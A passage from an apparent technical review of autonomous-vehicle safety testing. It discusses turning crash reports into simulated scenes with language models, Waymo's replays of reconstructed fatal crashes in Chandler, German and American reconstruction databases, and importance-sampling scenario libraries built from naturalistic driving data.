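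Crash reports can also be wrong. Investigators rely partly on what drivers tell them, and a driver who ran a red light has an incentive to say it was green. *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (2025) notes that official reports in several countries contain errors and internal contradictions. A simulated scene can therefore match its report exactly and still misrepresent the crash. *Ozone* (2026), which describes a platform for transport research, calls tracks built from reports "report-consistent scenarios" rather than measured truth.

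TRACE has the strictest checks of the programs discussed here. The simulated crash must happen within 5 metres of the reported place, and each car must travel in the reported direction (left, right or straight). The points of impact must match to within two positions on a clock face, a generous margin that accepts five of the twelve positions. Of 100 fatal-crash reports, 52 made it through the whole process.

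Researchers could run a better test on some crashes. CISS includes event data recorder speeds for some of its vehicles, so they could leave these out of the program's input and compare them with the speeds it generates. None of the four programs in the table was tested this way. The physical reconstructions in the next section start from evidence like these recorded speeds.

### What gets added

Li and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes invent details, but most of the additions in these scenes are deliberate, because a simulator cannot run a car whose speed is "unknown". Guo and colleagues justify their default values by arguing that anything a report leaves out was "not crucial to the accident". This is a poor assumption for speeds and distances, as the example above shows.

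Models can recognise missing information if they are allowed to answer "unknown". Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, gave six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, police narratives of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas, averaging 35 words each. The models had to code six items, such as the manner of collision and the light conditions, and answer "unknown" when the text gave too little information. All six did so for more than half of the values. For light conditions, all six answered "unknown" in 99.5% of crashes. When the models gave a different answer, it matched the official code 88% to 95% of the time.

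A better model can't fix this, because the information isn't in the text. Defaults can look harmless because, in the study, always choosing the most common code would have matched the official record 77% of the time, twice as often as the best model did. A program that assumes a dry road would be right for 84% of these crashes, but wrong for every crash in which a wet or icy road mattered.

When a report doesn't make clear which way two vehicles were facing, Safa and colleagues' program assumes opposite directions, which they describe as the riskiest arrangement. This is sensible for finding failures, but it turns ambiguous reports into possible head-on crashes. CrashAgent can add vehicles that were not in the report to make a scene more complex, and Txt2Sce adds obstacles.

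The simplest remedy is to label every value as reported, inferred or invented, and to run the scene with a range of values for each invented one. Safa and colleagues do the second part by treating speeds and positions as ranges, but a range such as 8 to 12 m/s is still a guess about how people drive. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) questions whether simulations made from NHTSA reports are realistic enough to support a safety claim. It avoids the problem by keeping the reports as text, which a model uses to assess whether a current situation is dangerous.

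### A vivid library with the wrong proportions

None of these collections keeps national proportions, and the distortions start before a language model processes the reports. NMVCCS, CISS and CIREN each have their own rules for choosing which crashes to investigate, and CIREN concentrates on injuries. CISS gives each case a sampling weight, as CRSS does, but a random draw of 150 reports ignores those weights.

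The researchers then select again. Guo and colleagues sorted reports by crash type and sampled from each group. Ji and colleagues used a keyword search for rear-end crashes to remove 207 of their 387 reports, then kept one scene for each group of similar crashes. Both of Ji's steps are reasonable if the aim is variety, but the first removes what Wiacek found to be the most common type of AV crash, and the second counts a situation that happened 20 times the same as one that happened once.

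The mix of crashes changes further when reports fail to become scenes. TRACE lost 17 of its 100 reports because it can't handle overpasses and tunnels, 18 because of incomplete or inconsistent data, and 13 because the simulated cars never collided. Of the remaining 52, 23 were head-on and only 3 were rear-end. Much of that imbalance comes from starting with fatal crashes, but the losses are unlikely to be random. SoVAR's success rates would change the mix less. If they applied to its 200 test reports, T-junctions would fall from 26.5% of the reports to about 23% of the scenes.

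*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) introduces CrashSim, which is meant to keep the real distribution of crash types across the scenes it generates. A simpler method for someone working from reports would be to keep each case's weight and, when some reports can't be turned into scenes, raise the weights of similar cases that can. NHTSA adjusts weights this way for police reports it cannot obtain. This doesn't help when a whole group is missing, such as TRACE's crashes on overpasses, because no similar cases remain.

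## Waymo's simulation of reconstructed fatal crashes

Crash reconstruction uses physical evidence to estimate speeds and distances, most of which the programs in the previous section had to invent. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) used reconstructions of ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs part of its driverless taxi service. They replaced the human drivers one at a time with a simulated Waymo car. Waymo described this in a blog post, *Replaying real life* (2021), as the first such evaluation that an AV company had shared.

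### Where the paths and speeds come from

In a reconstruction, skid marks and resting positions narrow down the paths the vehicles took, and the damage indicates how hard they hit each other. Many cars also have an event data recorder, a device that stores speed, braking and similar readings a few times a second for the last seconds before a crash. At two readings a second, a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres between readings, so the investigator has to estimate exactly when the driver braked. The recorder doesn't store the car's position on the road, so the investigator has to work that out from the scene.

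For the Chandler crashes, Waymo requested police reports, diagrams, photographs, witness statements, recorder data and surveillance footage. Some cases had much more of this material than others. An outside engineering firm then produced a single reconstruction of each crash, including the road users' paths and speeds, the vehicles' dimensions and the timing of any traffic signals. The firm's staff did not know what the reconstructions were for or that Waymo would use them.

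### From 107 crashes to 91 simulations

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. Waymo obtained usable records for 92 of them and dropped one because the road had since changed too much. The first collisions in the other 91 crashes involved 166 road users whom the software might have replaced.

The researchers excluded 56 of these road users because a Waymo car could not sensibly replace them: 29 motorcyclists, 17 pedestrians, 4 cyclists, 4 heavy vehicles and 2 vehicles with trailers. The cars that hit the pedestrians and motorcyclists could stay in the study. The researchers excluded another 19 road users because Waymo had no suitable map of their route or the speed limit was above 45 mph. This left 91 vehicles in 72 crashes. The road was dry in every crash for which police had coded the surface.

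The researchers started from every fatal crash in one city, Chandler, so they needed no sampling weights, but their results describe only that city. Chandler has a larger share of crossing and turning crashes than the rest of the Phoenix area, where pedestrian crashes are more common and single-vehicle crashes less common than in the rest of the country. Scanlon and colleagues describe an "ODD dilemma", in which a national sample such as CRSS is large but covers roads where the system may never drive, while a local set matches the system's roads but is small.

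### Replacing one driver

The researchers labeled each vehicle as either the initiator, the road user who made the first surprising move, or the responder, the one who had to react. The labels are not findings of legal fault. In the left-turn crash from the earlier sections, the turning driver would normally be the initiator and the oncoming driver the responder. There were 52 initiators and 39 responders in the 91 simulations.

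The simulation can't simply put the software where the human driver was when the other car began its turn. Suppose the oncoming driver was doing 45 mph in a 35 mph zone, was 40 metres from the turning car's path when the turn began, and collided with it two seconds later. From the same position, a Waymo car travelling at the speed limit, with a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s², would stop 7 metres short. It would avoid the crash mostly because it had more time than the human did.

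The researchers therefore aligned the two vehicles in time. For responders, the procedure had six steps:

1. Load the reconstructed crash into a simulator with a three-dimensional map of the real place.
2. Find where the human driver was when any evasive action began.
3. Extend that driver's path as if there had been no evasive action and no other vehicle.
4. Work out where and when the two road users' paths would overlap.
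5. Run the Waymo software at its normal speed, without the other vehicle, and time it to reach the same place at the same moment.
6. Start the Waymo car far enough back that the other vehicle is outside its sensor range, put the other vehicle back, and let the software drive.

In the example, the Waymo car would now be only 31 metres from the turning car's path when the turn begins. If the turning car hadn't yet cleared the road, the Waymo car would brake but still hit it at about 5 m/s. This test is harder and fairer, but it removes one benefit of obeying the speed limit, since a slower car might have arrived after the turning car had gone.

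When the initiator had run a red light, the researchers gave the software a green light during alignment so that it would arrive on time, then switched the light back to red for the real test.

### What the method assumes

This kind of counterfactual simulation assumes that the other road user would have behaved the same way whoever was driving. Scanlon and colleagues also removed any braking or swerving the other road user did in the real crash. They consider this conservative because real drivers often try to avoid a collision. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* also keeps the other vehicle on a predetermined path. By contrast, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) modelled other road users' reactions where needed when it simulated what Waymo's cars would have done if a safety driver had not taken over. One reason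 was that a simulated car may slow down more than the real one did, so that the recorded car behind appears to drive through it.

The alignment also assumes that the Waymo car would still have been in the conflict. A driver may have misjudged a left turn because the oncoming car was speeding, and might have judged it correctly if that car had been slower. The study therefore measures how the software handles a conflict, not how often it would encounter one.

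The reconstructions mostly leave out uninvolved traffic. The simulations therefore can't include stopped cars that might have hidden a turning car, or a vehicle close behind that might have hit a Waymo car when it braked hard.

### Results in each role

Scanlon and colleagues ran each simulation five times with the February 2021 software and counted the worst outcome. If they didn't know when a signal had turned amber, they tried the possible times at half-second intervals and again counted the worst outcome. The initiator figure for intersections below is the total minus the other types.

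| Type of crash | Initiator runs (all avoided) | Responder runs | Avoided | Milder | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 36 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vehicle | 6 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Cyclist | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rear-end | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Head-on | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **52** | **39** | **32 (82%)** | **4 (10%)** | **3 (8%)** |

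The perfect score for initiators is not very impressive, because the human initiators had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without enough of a gap. Software that obeys signals and stays in its lane will not repeat those errors. Every crash in the set began with a human mistake, so the simulations can't show whether the software would make errors that no human made.

In the more informative responder simulations, the software avoided 32 crashes, 20 of them without an urgent manoeuvre, which the researchers define as braking above 0.5 g or steering sharply. In those 20, it had slowed early or kept a safe distance. They make up 62.5% of the avoided crashes, though Waymo's blog post claims that smooth driving was enough "in the vast majority of events".

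In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind while the Waymo was stopped, pulling away from a light or driving at a constant speed. The simulation therefore shows no benefit in rear-end collisions with the AV in front, the most common type in Wiacek's count of real AV crashes.

All four milder crashes involved a left turn across the Waymo car's path. Seven responder runs match the left-turn crash from the earlier sections, with the Waymo car going straight and the initiator turning from the opposite direction. The software avoided four of these collisions and reduced the impact speed in the other three, from 51 to 29 mph, 42 to 24 mph and 39 to 13 mph. In the fourth milder crash, a motorcycle turned out of a side road and the impact speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph.

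Every road in the study had a speed limit of 45 mph or less, so the driver in the 51 mph impact was still speeding when the crash happened. Reconstruction captured that speed, but a program like SoVAR, which caps every car at the speed limit, could not have reproduced the crash.

To decide whether a crash was milder, the researchers estimated the risk of serious injury from the change in each vehicle's speed and the direction of the force. The estimated risk in the four original crashes was only 11% to 48%, although somebody died in each. The estimates are for a typical person in a crash of that severity, whereas the people who died may have been old or frail. The percentages are therefore better for comparing two versions of the same crash than for predicting lives saved.

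### Comparison with an attentive driver

Police reported that many of the original drivers were impaired, so outperforming them is a low bar. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. The comparison dates from 2022 and reuses the Waymo results of the 2021 study, so the 2026 paper provides no new evidence about Waymo's current software.

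The modelled driver's response time depends on how quickly the situation becomes surprising. The driver takes longer to respond to a car that slowly edges out than to one that suddenly swings across the road. Waymo fitted the response times to recordings of human crashes and near-crashes. Once the driver responds, braking reaches a maximum deceleration of 8.3 m/s² in about 0.3 seconds, with or without a swerve.

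The model copies the Waymo car's behaviour before the conflict, including its speed, so the comparison covers only the emergency response. It excludes the three rear-end crashes, which neither Waymo's software nor the model could have avoided, and the 20 crashes that Waymo's ordinary driving had already prevented. In the remaining 16 conflicts, Waymo's software avoided 12 collisions and the model avoided 10.

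The researchers measured the reduction in injury risk as

benefit = 1 − Σ pᵢ(simulated) / Σ pᵢ(original),

where pᵢ is the highest risk of serious injury to anyone in crash i. The benefit was 93% for the software and 84% for the model. In one case the model did slightly worse than the original driver, who had been travelling just below the speed limit, while the model inherited Waymo's speed at the limit.

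The difference in avoided collisions comes from two crashes. If the software and the model were equally good, there would still be a one in four chance that both crashes favoured the software. The injury results are more consistent, since the software had the lower risk in all six crashes that the model did not avoid. In three of those, the model had not started to react before the impact. Scanlon and colleagues attribute the software's advantage mainly to its earlier responses. The result therefore depends on one estimated human response time per scenario, and they did not test how a slightly faster or slower one would change it.

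The comparison also suggests that most of the benefit comes from being sober and attentive, driving at Waymo's speeds and keeping its distances. A person who did all of this would have prevented 30 of the 36 avoidable crashes, compared with 32 for Waymo's software.

### How much the numbers can bear

If the Chandler crashes are treated as a sample of future ones, the 82% avoidance rate across 39 responder runs has a 95% range of roughly 67% to 91%. The system avoided every crash in the initiator runs, but its true failure rate in that role could still be as high as about 6%.

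This range doesn't account for errors in the reconstructions, which can change whether the cars collide. In the aligned example above, the Waymo car hits the turning car at 5 m/s. If the turn had begun just 0.15 seconds earlier, the Waymo car would have stopped short of it. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that some intersection crashes were avoided by small margins and that some of the milder collisions might have been avoidable under slightly different conditions. Running each simulation five times doesn't account for these errors, because all five runs start from the same reconstruction. Researchers could vary the uncertain speeds and positions and report how often the software avoids the crash, as earlier studies of driver-assistance systems have done. Scanlon and colleagues left that for later work.

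Waymo tested its own product, choosing the crashes, the simulator and the definition of success, and outsiders cannot re-run the software. Several choices did make the test harder for the software, including the unresponsive other driver and the use of the worst run. Where witnesses disagreed about who had run a red light, the researchers put the Waymo car in the responder's role. The crashes become less useful as a test over time, because Waymo considers every collision it learns about for its larger set of development tests, and later versions of the software may have been tuned on them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study of driving on real roads, found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers.

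### Newer uses of the same approach

Waymo's larger set of tests also compares the software with a reference driver model, but it does not replay individual fatal crashes. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, which Waymo identified mainly from its own driving data. One new release braked earlier than its predecessor and had more simulated collisions, but Waymo accepted it because it still met the criteria. The earlier braking had also changed when the reference model began to react. This is a weakness of the benchmark, because a change in the tested car's approach can also change the standard it is judged against.

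In January 2026 Waymo applied the idea to a crash involving one of its own cars. A child ran out from behind a tall SUV in Santa Monica, and the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), its model of a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph, an impact with more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. But if the model again started from the Waymo car's own speed, it could not show whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child was nine years old and was crossing within a school zone. NHTSA (2026) noted other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby when it opened its own investigation.

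Waymo's latest study of fatal crashes, from October 2026, uses national data and a statistical model of exposure instead of replaying crashes. MATR's *Waymo Study Shows Removing Drunk Drivers Cuts Fatal Crashes Significantly* (2026) reports the study's estimate that removing impaired drivers would prevent up to 31% of fatal crashes.

### Germany's library of reconstructed motion

Scanlon and colleagues had to commission their reconstructions, whereas researchers in Germany have a standing collection, the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS). Since 1999, teams from Dresden and Hannover have gone to the scenes of about 2,000 injury accidents a year. By mid-2020 the database had about 38,300 accidents, with some 3,500 pieces of information on each, according to *Transfer of Reconstructed Real-World Accident Data into Scenario Catalogues* by Petzold, Unger and Liers.

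A companion database, the Pre-Crash Matrix, contains the motion data that CRSS lacks. For each reconstructed accident, it gives the participants' positions and speeds at short intervals for up to five seconds before the first collision. It had about 10,300 cases at the time of the study. A later section covers simulations of automated braking on GIDAS highway crashes.

Petzold and colleagues used both databases to build a catalogue of urban test scenarios. They weighted the accidents to match those in Germany in 2019, grouped them by manoeuvre, and calculated the range of speeds, paths and road widths in each group. A tester can choose the median values for a typical test or the extremes for a hard one. This fills in a logical scenario's parameters with real data. However, the medians may never have occurred together in any accident, and the extremes are even less likely to have done so.

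The researchers transferred three example scenarios into simulators, but the conversion needed manual work and expert judgement. They have since converted a few hundred of the simpler accidents automatically. GIDAS is not public, and outsiders usually get access through a research project or a company.

### Getting motion from American damage codes

Bauder, Lecheler and colleagues (2022), in *Determination of accident scenarios via freely available accident databases*, looked for a public substitute. NHTSA's CISS was the most detailed of the databases they surveyed that anyone can download. It includes codes for the damage to each vehicle, but no ready-made paths like those in the Pre-Crash Matrix.

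Bauder and colleagues set out the minimum that a simulation needs: each vehicle's initial speed, collision speed and braking, the vehicles' make and mass, the road condition, and the position and angle of the impact. The collision speed follows from the other values:

v(collision) = v(initial) + ∫ a dt,

where a is the acceleration, which is negative under braking. To find the point of impact, they used the codes that describe which part of each vehicle was damaged. A centre-of-gravity calculation turned these damage areas into a typical point of impact. With this method they derived the five most frequent arrangements of two colliding vehicles in CISS.

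The damage codes give evidence about the geometry of the impact, but much less about the seconds before it. Bauder and colleagues suggest using the speed limit when the initial speed is missing, and assuming either no braking or full braking when the braking is missing. The two braking assumptions lead to very different crashes. A car that starts at 15 m/s and brakes at 7 m/s² for the last second hits at 8 m/s. Without braking, it hits at 15 m/s, with 3.5 times the energy. An investigator can rule out some combinations of speed and braking by checking whether they would produce the recorded damage and final positions, but this requires reconstructing each crash, so it doesn't work for a typical impact point that represents a whole group of crashes.

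CISS has since grown. NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025) describes an increase from 32 to 40 data collection sites, and NHTSA has sought approval for 73. Before 2024, a crash qualified only if a passenger vehicle was towed away. Investigators now also cover crashes that killed or injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other non-motorist, excluding injuries that police recorded only as possible. In 2024 they investigated 5,290 crashes, including 383 that NHTSA counts as non-motorist crashes. Those 383 represent an estimated 91,721 crashes nationwide, with a standard error of about 11%. The Chandler study had ten pedestrian and three cyclist cases in the responder role from ten years of crashes, so a single year of CISS offers far more material for reconstruction.

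The 2024 sample represents about 2.9 million crashes, just under half of all police-reported crashes. The rest were too minor to qualify, so the sample suits tests of serious harm but leaves out most minor low-speed collisions.

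## Scenario libraries from naturalistic driving data

Crash reconstructions supply the motion that police codes lack, but recordings of ordinary driving are needed to show how often drivers meet the same situation and come through it unharmed. Since 2019, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues, mostly at the University of Michigan, have used such recordings to build scenario libraries, and later simulated traffic flows, that testers can use to estimate an AV's crash rate.

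### Exposure, and what a crash database holds instead

Let s stand for a situation, such as another car cutting in 12 metres ahead. Then

crash rate = Σ P(s) × P(crash | s),

summed over all situations. P(s) is the exposure, or how often the car meets the situation, whether or not a crash follows. P(crash | s) is the chance that it crashes there. A tester can estimate the first from recordings and the second by running the AV in simulation.

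A crash database mixes the two together, as the section on NHTSA's typology explained. By Bayes' rule, the share of crashes that happened in situation s is

P(s | crash) = P(crash | s) P(s) / P(crash),

and every term on the right describes human drivers. Another invented example, this time with rates per mile, shows how far this share can be from an AV's risk.

| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
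| Times met per million miles | 1,000 | 10 |
| Human crash chance | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of human crashes | 67% | 33% |
| AV crash chance | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| AV crashes per million miles | 0.01 | 1 |
| Share of AV crashes | 1% | 99% |

A tester who allocated tests by the human shares would run two thirds of them in situation A, which accounts for 1% of the AV's risk.

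The AV is still safer overall, with 1.01 crashes per million miles against 1.5 for human drivers. A tester can calculate the ratio of these rates without knowing the exposure. For each situation, the tester multiplies its share of human crashes by the AV's crash chance divided by the human's, then adds the results: 2/3 × 0.01 + 1/3 × 2 = 0.67. But this requires the human crash chance in each situation, which can't be calculated from crash records alone because they leave out drivers who got through safely. The calculation also misses AV crashes in situations where humans never crash, because those situations have a share of zero.

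### Drawing tests and weighting the results

The simplest way to estimate the crash rate is to draw situations as often as they occur on the road and count the crashes. In the example, 1,000 of every 1,010 situations are of type A, and the AV crashes about once in 1,000 tests. A more efficient tester draws from some other distribution q(s), which favours dangerous situations, and corrects for this with a weight:

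crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σ [P(sᵢ) / q(sᵢ)] × P(crash | sᵢ), with each sᵢ drawn from q.

This technique is called importance sampling. Suppose half of the tests are of type B. Type B makes up about 1% of real situations, so each crash in it gets a weight of 0.0099 / 0.5, or about 0.02. In 200 tests the AV would crash about ten times, all in B, and the estimated crash rate would be 10 × 0.02 / 200, or one crash per 1,000 situations, which is correct. Estimating the rate to within 30% with 90% confidence would take about 1,150 tests, compared with about 30,000 without importance sampling.

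The best q is proportional to P(s) × P(crash | s), which is the distribution of the AV's own crashes. A human crash database is therefore a reasonable guide to which situations to sample, to the extent that the AV crashes in the same situations as people. But the database doesn't contain P(s), so the weights can't be calculated from it.

The distribution q must also assign a nonzero probability to every situation in which the AV might crash. A tester who left out situation B would estimate 0.01 crashes per million miles instead of 1.01, and the results would not show the error.

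### Searching for likely and dangerous situations

Real driving involves too many situations to test them all, so testers have to choose which ones are worth testing. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (Feng et al., 2019) ranks each scenario by its "criticality", which is its exposure (how often it occurs in real driving) multiplied by the chance of a crash in it. A meteor strike, an example from the paper, is extremely dangerous but too rare to be a sensible test.

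The tested car's chance of crashing in each situation is unknown before the test, so the method estimates it with a surrogate model, a driver model fitted to human driving because little AV data was public. By Bayes' rule, a situation's criticality is proportional to its share of the surrogate's crashes. The library therefore resembles a database of a simulated human's crashes and, like tests built from real crash databases, relies on the assumption that AVs fail in roughly the same situations as people. Unlike in a real crash database, the exposure is known, so the weights are too.

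Most scenarios have a criticality of zero, which gives a search nothing to follow. The procedure therefore has three steps:

1. Score scenarios by a rough substitute that combines how close the stand-in comes to a collision with how far the scenario is from common ones.
2. Start from many scattered points and improve the score from each until the search reaches a critical scenario.
3. Spread out from there to neighbouring scenarios for as long as their criticality exceeds a threshold.

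The tester then draws most tests from this library, in proportion to their criticality, and a small share from outside it in case the AV fails in scenarios where the stand-in doesn't.

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II*, tried this on three cases. For cut-ins, they extracted 414,770 events from recordings made in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and described each by the gap and the difference in speed as the other car crossed the lane line. They divided these into steps of 2 metres and 0.4 m/s, which gave 3,420 possible scenarios, of which 184 entered the library. The estimate reached the chosen precision after 51 tests, compared with 96,300 tests drawn from the ordinary distribution, or 1,888 times as many.

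Only 5% of the 51 tests, or two or three, come from the 3,236 scenarios outside the library. If the AV had an unexpected fault in one of those scenarios, the run would almost certainly miss it. If a test did hit the fault, and the scenario made up one in a thousand cut-ins, that single crash would get a weight of about 65 and push the estimated crash rate above 100%. Feng and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased, but this means only that its estimates are correct on average over many repeated runs. With a fault of this kind, most runs would give an estimate that is too low, and a few would give an absurdly high one that would at least alert the tester.

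The other two cases were leaving a highway within 200 metres, where failure meant missing the exit, and following a car for 30 seconds. The speed-ups were 255-fold and 375,000-fold. Feng and colleagues attribute the wide range mainly to how closely the stand-in resembled the tested car. All the tested cars were simple simulated models.

### From short scenes to continuous traffic

Importance sampling becomes less efficient as scenes get longer and involve more cars. Each altered action by each car multiplies the weight by another likelihood ratio, so the number of tests needed can grow exponentially. The method suits a cut-in that lasts a few seconds, but not a drive among dozens of cars.

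Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, solved this by altering very little of the simulated traffic. They simulated ordinary highway traffic in which each car picks one of 33 actions every second (a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations). It picks each action with the probability that Michigan drivers chose it in the same position. The program intervenes only when a nearby car could endanger the AV, by finding the most critical car and making its dangerous actions more likely. It altered only about 1.5% to 1.7% of the manoeuvres near the AV.

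Each altered moment in a run has a ratio, the natural chance of the chosen action divided by its altered chance, and the run's weight is the product of these ratios. For example, if drivers in some position cut in once in 10,000 seconds and the program raises that chance to one in two, a crash that follows counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated AVs. One crashed every 513,000 miles, close to the 479,000 miles they give for human drivers on highways, and the other crashed every 1.54 million miles. They split the second AV's crashes into five types, such as rear-end collisions with the AV in front. After weighting, the rate of each type agreed with the rate in unaltered traffic, within the precision of the estimates.

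The justification for altering one car at a time is that 91.5% of the deaths in FARS for 2018 were in crashes of one or two vehicles. This supports the choice for crashes between vehicles, but the figure also includes crashes in which a single car ran off the road, and the simulation has none of these.

### Training the traffic to test the car

The 2021 rules for altering the traffic were partly hand-made. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide how likely the dangerous manoeuvre should be at each moment. The network learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The reward penalises crashes with large weights because they make the estimate unstable.

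Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this kind of task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and contains no information about crashes. Dense reinforcement learning deletes these moments and joins up the rest. In a simpler demonstration, where the network only had to make the AV crash, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while the ordinary version made no progress.

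Feng and colleagues checked the method against a very large simulation of unaltered traffic. The AV crashed in about one in 6.3 million of the ordinary runs and one in 310 of the altered ones. After weighting, the results from the altered runs agreed with those from the ordinary runs on the overall crash rate, the types of crash and the speed difference at impact. The team then drove a real Lincoln sedan, running the open-source software Autoware, on two test tracks among virtual cars that the software processed as real.

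| Year | What was simulated | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests with the method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cut-in | 96,300 | 51 | 1,888 |
| 2019 | Highway exit | 660,000 | 2,600 | 255 |
| 2019 | Following a car for 30 s | 18.75 million | 50 | 375,000 |
| 2021 | Highway, first simulated AV | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 |
| 2021 | Highway, second simulated AV | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 |
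| 2023 | Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 |
| 2023 | German roundabout | 8.91 million | 3,760 | about 2,370 |
| 2023 | Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| 2023 | Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

The speed-ups depend on the car as well as the method. The number of ordinary tests needed is inversely proportional to the crash rate, so a safer car produces a larger speed-up. For the real car, the comparison is with a calculated number of ordinary tests, because driving 25 million test runs on a track is not feasible. Feng and colleagues call the estimates unbiased in the sense that, on average, they equal the result in the simulated ordinary traffic. Whether they equal the result on a real road depends on how good that simulation is.

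### A test for approving AVs

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose that an independent body use these methods in a two-part test. In the first part, which resembles a human driving test, the AV passes or fails each of a set of scenarios, such as car-following and cut-ins, at several levels of risk. The second part estimates the AV's crash rate in the altered traffic. Neither part requires access to the AV's software.

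The first part covers ordinary situations as well as dangerous ones. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of AV crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a test made up only of rare emergencies could miss most of the situations that lead to crashes.

The second part measures how the AV's own driving changes its exposure, which a set of fixed scenarios can't do. In the invented example, the AV met situation B as often as people did, ten times per million miles. An AV that avoids lingering in other drivers' blind spots will have fewer cars cut in on it. If it met B only five times per million miles, its crash rate would fall from 1.01 to 0.51. An AV that brakes hard for no good reason may cause the car behind to hit it. Scanlon and colleagues' replays of fatal crashes could show neither effect, because they timed the Waymo car to arrive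 in the conflict.

This work also uses crash records in places. An earlier paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), cites Michigan's crash statistics and NHTSA's 2011–2015 pre-crash scenarios.

### What the recordings contain

The Michigan studies mostly use data from the Safety Pilot project, which recorded 34.9 million miles driven by 2,842 vehicles in Ann Arbor. Only 98 sedans had the equipment to measure distances to other cars and lane markings. A second project recorded 108 drivers, who shared 16 cars, for more than 40 days. For the 2021 study, Feng and colleagues kept only highway driving at 20 to 40 m/s in daylight on dry roads. This left 186 million data points, but only 14,000 lane changes.

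Three other collections appear often in scenario research. SHRP2, named after the second Strategic Highway Research Program, contains data recorded between 2010 and 2013 by cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,000 American volunteers. The German highD dataset contains drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles at six highway sites. nuScenes comes from cars with cameras, radar and laser scanners in Boston and Singapore. According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, it has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each.

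The last column below applies the national average of one vehicle in a police-reported crash per 300,000 miles.

| Dataset | Amount of driving | Police-reported crashes to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Pilot | 34.9 million miles | about 120 |
| SHRP2 | more than 30 million miles | more than 100 |
| highD | 16.5 hours of filming, 28,000 vehicle miles | 0.1 |
| nuScenes | 5.6 hours | under 0.001 |

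CRSS, by comparison, adds about 50,000 crash records a year. SHRP2 captured more crashes than the table suggests, though fewer than 2,000, because its cameras also recorded minor events such as a tyre hitting a kerb. SHRP2 is the only one of the four datasets that researchers commonly use for motion data from real crashes. The drone footage in highD measures ordinary gaps and lane changes precisely, but only on those six stretches of road. nuScenes is too small to measure exposure, and its makers picked the scenes for variety and interest, so it is mainly useful as a source of realistic starting points for test scenarios.

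### Where the exposure figures fail

Exposure rates measured in one place may be wrong for another. The Michigan team's later simulations use data from sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit, according to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), a page from the research centre that helped fund the work. If drivers in another city met situation B 40 times per million miles instead of ten, the invented AV would have four times as many crashes there, with no change to the car.

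Rare behaviour is a harder problem, because it is missing even from recordings made in the right place. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) use "curse of rarity" to mean that dangerous events are so rare, among so many possible combinations of circumstances, that most data contain very little information about them. If only one sample in a million is relevant, the variance in a neural network's training signal can be a million times larger than if the network learned from the relevant samples alone.

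The same scarcity affects the simulated drivers. A manoeuvre that happens once in 50,000 lane changes would probably be absent from a dataset of 14,000. A model based on observed frequencies then gives it a probability of zero, and importance sampling can't repair this, because a situation with P(s) = 0 has a weight of zero even if the tester simulates it. Small errors also matter when the model does include a rare manoeuvre. If the true chance is one in a million and the model makes it two in a million, the estimated rate of crashes caused by that manoeuvre doubles. Liu and Feng's 2022 version of the paper warns that a small absolute error could be fatal for behaviour models in general.

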